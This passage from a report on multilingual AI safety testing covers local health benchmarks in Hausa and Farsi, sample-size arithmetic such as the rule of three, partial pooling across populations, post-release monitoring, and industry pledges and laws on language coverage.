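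The company should test the version that local people will use. Five small models that can run offline on an ordinary computer averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. Llama 3.1 answered a substantial minority of the Hausa questions in Swahili, and the two models with medical training did no better than the others. A leading model, accessed through Google's Gemini service, scored 2.00 in English and 1.75 in Hausa. A Nigerian clinic with a poor connection would probably use one of the small models, so a good result for the leading model would not help the clinic.

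The two raters used national guidelines to decide many of the scores. For example, they rated an answer that recommended chloroquine for malaria as harmful because Nigeria prohibits the drug for the main form of the disease. But they still disagreed about harm in 22 answers, mostly because one counted garbled replies to emergencies as harmful and the other did not. The raw scores rated 38% of the small models' Hausa answers as harmful, but this fell to 25% after the researchers resolved the disagreements with a new rule. A company would do better to write such a rule and test it on a few answers before grading starts.

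Trying out the questions would also help. One of the Hausa questions used a Yoruba word for a traditional remedy, which seems to have confused the models.

Generic standards can miss local dangers. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, a test published by Mozilla.ai, used 30 questions that asylum seekers or asylum officials might ask, in English and Farsi. Advice to contact one's embassy can expose a political refugee to arrest or persecution, even though it looks harmless. The researchers also checked three automated judges. When the same rules were in Farsi instead of English, the score from one judge, Glider, changed by at least two points on a five-point scale for 22 to 32 of each chatbot's 60 answers. Only one person graded the answers by hand, but that doesn't affect this result, which compares Glider's scores with each other.

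Writing questions for every country is slow, so researchers have tried to speed it up. *BabelSafe (2026)* uses templates to turn official documents into test items, which can then be updated when a law changes. Many of its sources are rules about AI itself, such as Saudi Arabia's AI ethics principles and the EU AI Act, which is the source for the German, Italian and Spanish items. Such rules are unlikely to mention a local fraud or a banned malaria drug.

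MLCommons is using the slower method to build a benchmark that combines text and images. Partners in each region write the prompts and decide what a good answer is. By March 2026 they had more than 7,000 prompts from four places, and the aim is to cover at least six regions in East and South Asia.

### How many prompts a test needs

Oladimeji and colleagues conclude that a leading model met the standard for clinical use in Hausa. It gave no harmful answers, but it gave at most 12 answers in Hausa. A model that answers harmfully 20% of the time would have about a 7% chance of giving no harmful answers to 12 questions.

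In general, if the true rate is $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 12 answers, the exact limit is 22%. In Gaikwad's test, none of 75 English responses were unsafe, which rules out only rates above about 4%. (The 4.9% given earlier is the upper end of a two-sided interval.) E5 uses the same arithmetic when it recommends about 300 patients for serious side effects that occur in around 1% of people.

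Showing that a failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, so showing it for 20 populations takes about 60,000 at minimum. A company that runs only this minimum will probably see a failure in at least one population, even if the true rate is well below the limit. If the rate is 0.01% everywhere, for example, the chatbot has a 74% chance of no failures in one population but only about a 0.2% chance of none in all 20. The company can avoid most of these false alarms by running more trials and deciding in advance to allow a few failures.

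| Failures allowed | Trials per population | Trials in 20 populations | Chance of passing in one | Chance of passing in all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 60,000 | 74% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 95,000 | 92% | 18% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 126,000 | 97% | 59% |
| 3 | 7,750 | 155,000 | 99% | 85% |

Testing many populations also gives a bad chatbot more chances to pass in at least one by luck. If its rate were exactly 0.1% in all 20 populations, it would pass in one of them on average.

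A looser limit needs far fewer trials. In the Kenyan example, the expected rate is $p_1$ = 1% and the limit is $p_0$ = 2%. To have an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below the limit if it really is 1%, the company needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0 - p_1}\right)^2 \approx 990$$

prompts. If it allowed a margin of only half a percentage point, so that $p_0$ = 1.5%, it would need about 3,200.

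These numbers hold only if the judge catches every harmful response. If it catches only a share $s$ of them and flags none of $n$ responses, the true rate is at most about $3/(ns)$. The judge in the Japanese tests caught 51% of one model's unacceptable responses and 37% of another's. With that judge, 3,000 responses without a flag would rule out only rates above about 0.2% and 0.27%, respectively.

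An efficient way to test the judge is to give it a few hundred Swahili responses that Kenyan reviewers have already marked as harmful and count how many it flags. Having people check a random sample of the unflagged responses doesn't help much, because finding no harmful ones among 300 only rules out a rate above 1%.

The trials also have to be independent. Sending each of 300 prompts ten times gives 3,000 responses, but responses to the same prompt tend to be alike. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the 3,000 responses carry about as much information as 3,000/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or 545, independent ones, and a clean result rules out only rates above 0.55%. The limit also applies only to requests like those in the test, so a clean result on 3,000 questions generated by a language model is weak evidence about how the tested model will respond to questions from Kenyans.

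### Combining results from several populations

Pooling trials across populations gets around these numbers only if the company assumes that every population has the same rate, which is what it wanted to find out. With 150 clean trials in each of 20 populations, the total is 3,000, and the average rate across the 20 is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. But the 150 trials in any one population rule out only rates above 2%. One population could have a rate of nearly 2% and the other 19 a rate of zero, and the pooled result would look the same.

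A more careful method, called *partial pooling*, assumes only that the rates are similar. It combines $k$ failures in $n$ local trials with the average rate $\bar p$ in the other populations:

$$\tilde p = \frac{m\,\bar p + k}{m + n}$$

Here $m$ is the number of trials that the other populations' results count as. Statisticians estimate $m$ from how much the populations differ, and it is larger when they are more alike. Suppose the average rate is 0.5% and $m$ is 400, which is equivalent to 2 harmful responses in 400 trials. If 5 of 100 responses in a new language are harmful, the measured rate is 5%, but the estimate is (2 + 5)/500, or 1.4%.

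Pooling the new language's result with those from other languages is sensible if nothing sets the new language apart, because a high rate in a small test is often partly due to chance. But it is a serious mistake if the other languages are French, German and Spanish and the new one is Twi, for which developers have far less training text. Pooling then makes the result look more normal just when the company should worry about it. Testers can reduce the problem by pooling only populations that are similar in relevant ways, such as the amount of training text or the quality of local health care.

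Pooling also provides little information about untested populations. Suppose a company randomly picks 20 of the populations it serves, and the chatbot passes in every one. The rule of three applies to populations too, and by the exact formula, up to 14% of the others could still fail. Testing more prompts in the same 20 populations would not lower that figure.

### Checking after release

A company can use monitoring to correct a wrong forecast if it decides beforehand what result would trigger an investigation. Suppose it has claimed that 0.1% of conversations are harmful, and it reviews 10,000 local conversations a month. It should expect about 10 harmful ones. If it investigates whenever it finds 16 or more, it will investigate about one month in 20 even if the claimed rate is correct, and 84% of the time if the true rate is double that. In a country with only 1,000 conversations a month,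 the same doubling would raise the expected number from one to two, and the company might not notice for a long time.

The company also needs a way for people to report problems in their own language, because it will miss harms that neither its judge nor its reviewers recognise. It should repeat at least part of the local test after each major update, since safety training or filters may have changed.

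### What companies recommend and have promised

The most detailed guidance is the Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 brief on the most dangerous kinds of misuse. It sets out three tiers of language coverage, from full tests to a minimum safety standard for languages with little data. Developers should choose the tiers based on the number of speakers, the presence of dangerous groups, the variety of scripts and language families, and the chance that attackers will exploit a gap. They should validate an LLM judge separately in each language before relying on it. They should also report results by language, type of harm and attack method, along with how much the raters disagreed, instead of a single score.

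The forum also wants developers to test the model and the finished product separately, because a failure in Swahili may come from the model or from a filter that doesn't work in Swahili, and each needs a different fix. These recommendations fit the evidence from the multilingual tests well. But the brief doesn't give a number of prompts, a margin or a pass mark for any tier, so a company could follow it with only 50 prompts per language.

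Each test in another language needs people who know both that language and the subject, such as virology, and there are few of them. Dangerous test questions may also fall under export controls, which limit who may see them in other countries, and every translator or translation service used adds a risk that the questions could leak.

In February 2026, companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and India's Sarvam AI made two voluntary promises at a summit in New Delhi. According to The Asia Group's *India's AI Trajectory* (2026), they promised to publish anonymised data on how people use AI by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, and to improve how they test their systems in different languages, cultures and local settings. The usage data could matter as much for safety as the improved testing, because outsiders need it to reweight a test.

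Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who called it a good sign that there were any commitments at all. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, worry that the companies will treat the promise as a formality. They want tests designed with local experts, evaluators independent of the companies, and published results. They also want tests for particular uses. For example, a service that gives reproductive health advice in Tagalog needs a test on that subject that accounts for social barriers in the Philippines.

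Companies are expected to report their progress through channels such as the Hiroshima framework, a voluntary system set up by the G7 countries. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page says reports received by September 1, 2026 will feed into its next review. Munkhbayar, Nadgir and colleagues (2026) reviewed the first round and found that the framework's flexibility attracts a wide range of participants but makes their reports hard to compare. For example, one company could report a test in 40 languages and another a test in four, with no common measure for comparing their findings.

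In September 2026, 60 signatories, including AI companies, governments and charities, made a separate pledge to help the estimated 3.4 billion speakers of underrepresented languages use AI in their own language within five years (Gibson, 2026, *Five-year goal to help 3bn people use AI in their own language*). They plan to track progress with shared benchmarks. If the pledge widens access, the need for local safety tests will grow.

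Public benchmarks still cover few languages. MLCommons' *Expanding AILuminate* describes research on covering more of Asia, in languages including Tamil, Malay and Korean, and on adapting both the prompts and the hazard categories for each region.

### What the law requires

Laws require less than the industry's own guidance recommends. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI (2024)*, a policy proposal for the European Union, argued that it was too early to require a particular score because there was no agreed test of multilingual safety. It proposed requiring developers to publish how capable and safe their models are in each language, and said lawmakers could add minimum scores once standards existed.

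The rules adopted since then don't go that far. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers for evaluations with external validity (results should indicate how a model behaves outside the test), but leaves them to work out what that requires for different users. California's SB 53, a state law on the most advanced models, requires developers to list the languages a new model supports, but not to show that the model is safe in those languages. Both focus on catastrophic risks, so a chatbot's advice in Hausa about malaria is largely outside their scope.

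### Many populations or a few

Grading costs less than the sample sizes suggest. If a reviewer can read 30 responses an hour, 60,000 responses take 2,000 hours, about one person's working year. A company with hundreds of millions of users can easily afford that, but a small firm or a charity can't. Even a large company may struggle to find realistic questions and suitable reviewers, such as Hausa-speaking doctors, for 20 populations, and to repeat the work after the next update.

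This is a reason to run a few good tests. Twenty machine-translated tests with an unchecked judge may cost more than three that local experts wrote and graded, and could still miss the chloroquine. A company could choose the three populations by how many people are at risk, how bad the harm could be, and how much they differ from the populations it has already tested. Under E5, regulators similarly ask for new trials only where they have a reason to expect a difference.

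This approach can fail because testers don't always know where to expect a difference. On XL-SafetyBench, Grok-4.20 resisted nearly all the American attacks but only about half of the Spanish ones. Spanish is among the languages with the most training text, so a company that tested only populations whose languages have little of it would have left out Spain.

A small test can detect a very high attack success rate like this one, though it can't show that a rate is low. With 20 attacks per country, the company would have expected fewer than one success in the United States and nearly ten in Spain.

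A company can therefore combine the two. It could send the chatbot 300 prompts in each of 20 populations, which is enough to rule out failure rates above 1% if there are no failures. It could then raise the number to 3,000 in the three populations where the screening or the stakes are most worrying. That takes 17 × 300 + 3 × 3,000 = 14,100 prompts, less than a quarter of the 60,000. In the other 17 populations, the company can claim only that the rate is below 1%. That may be enough for ordinary advice but not for help with a weapon, and an attacker can use any of the 20 languages.
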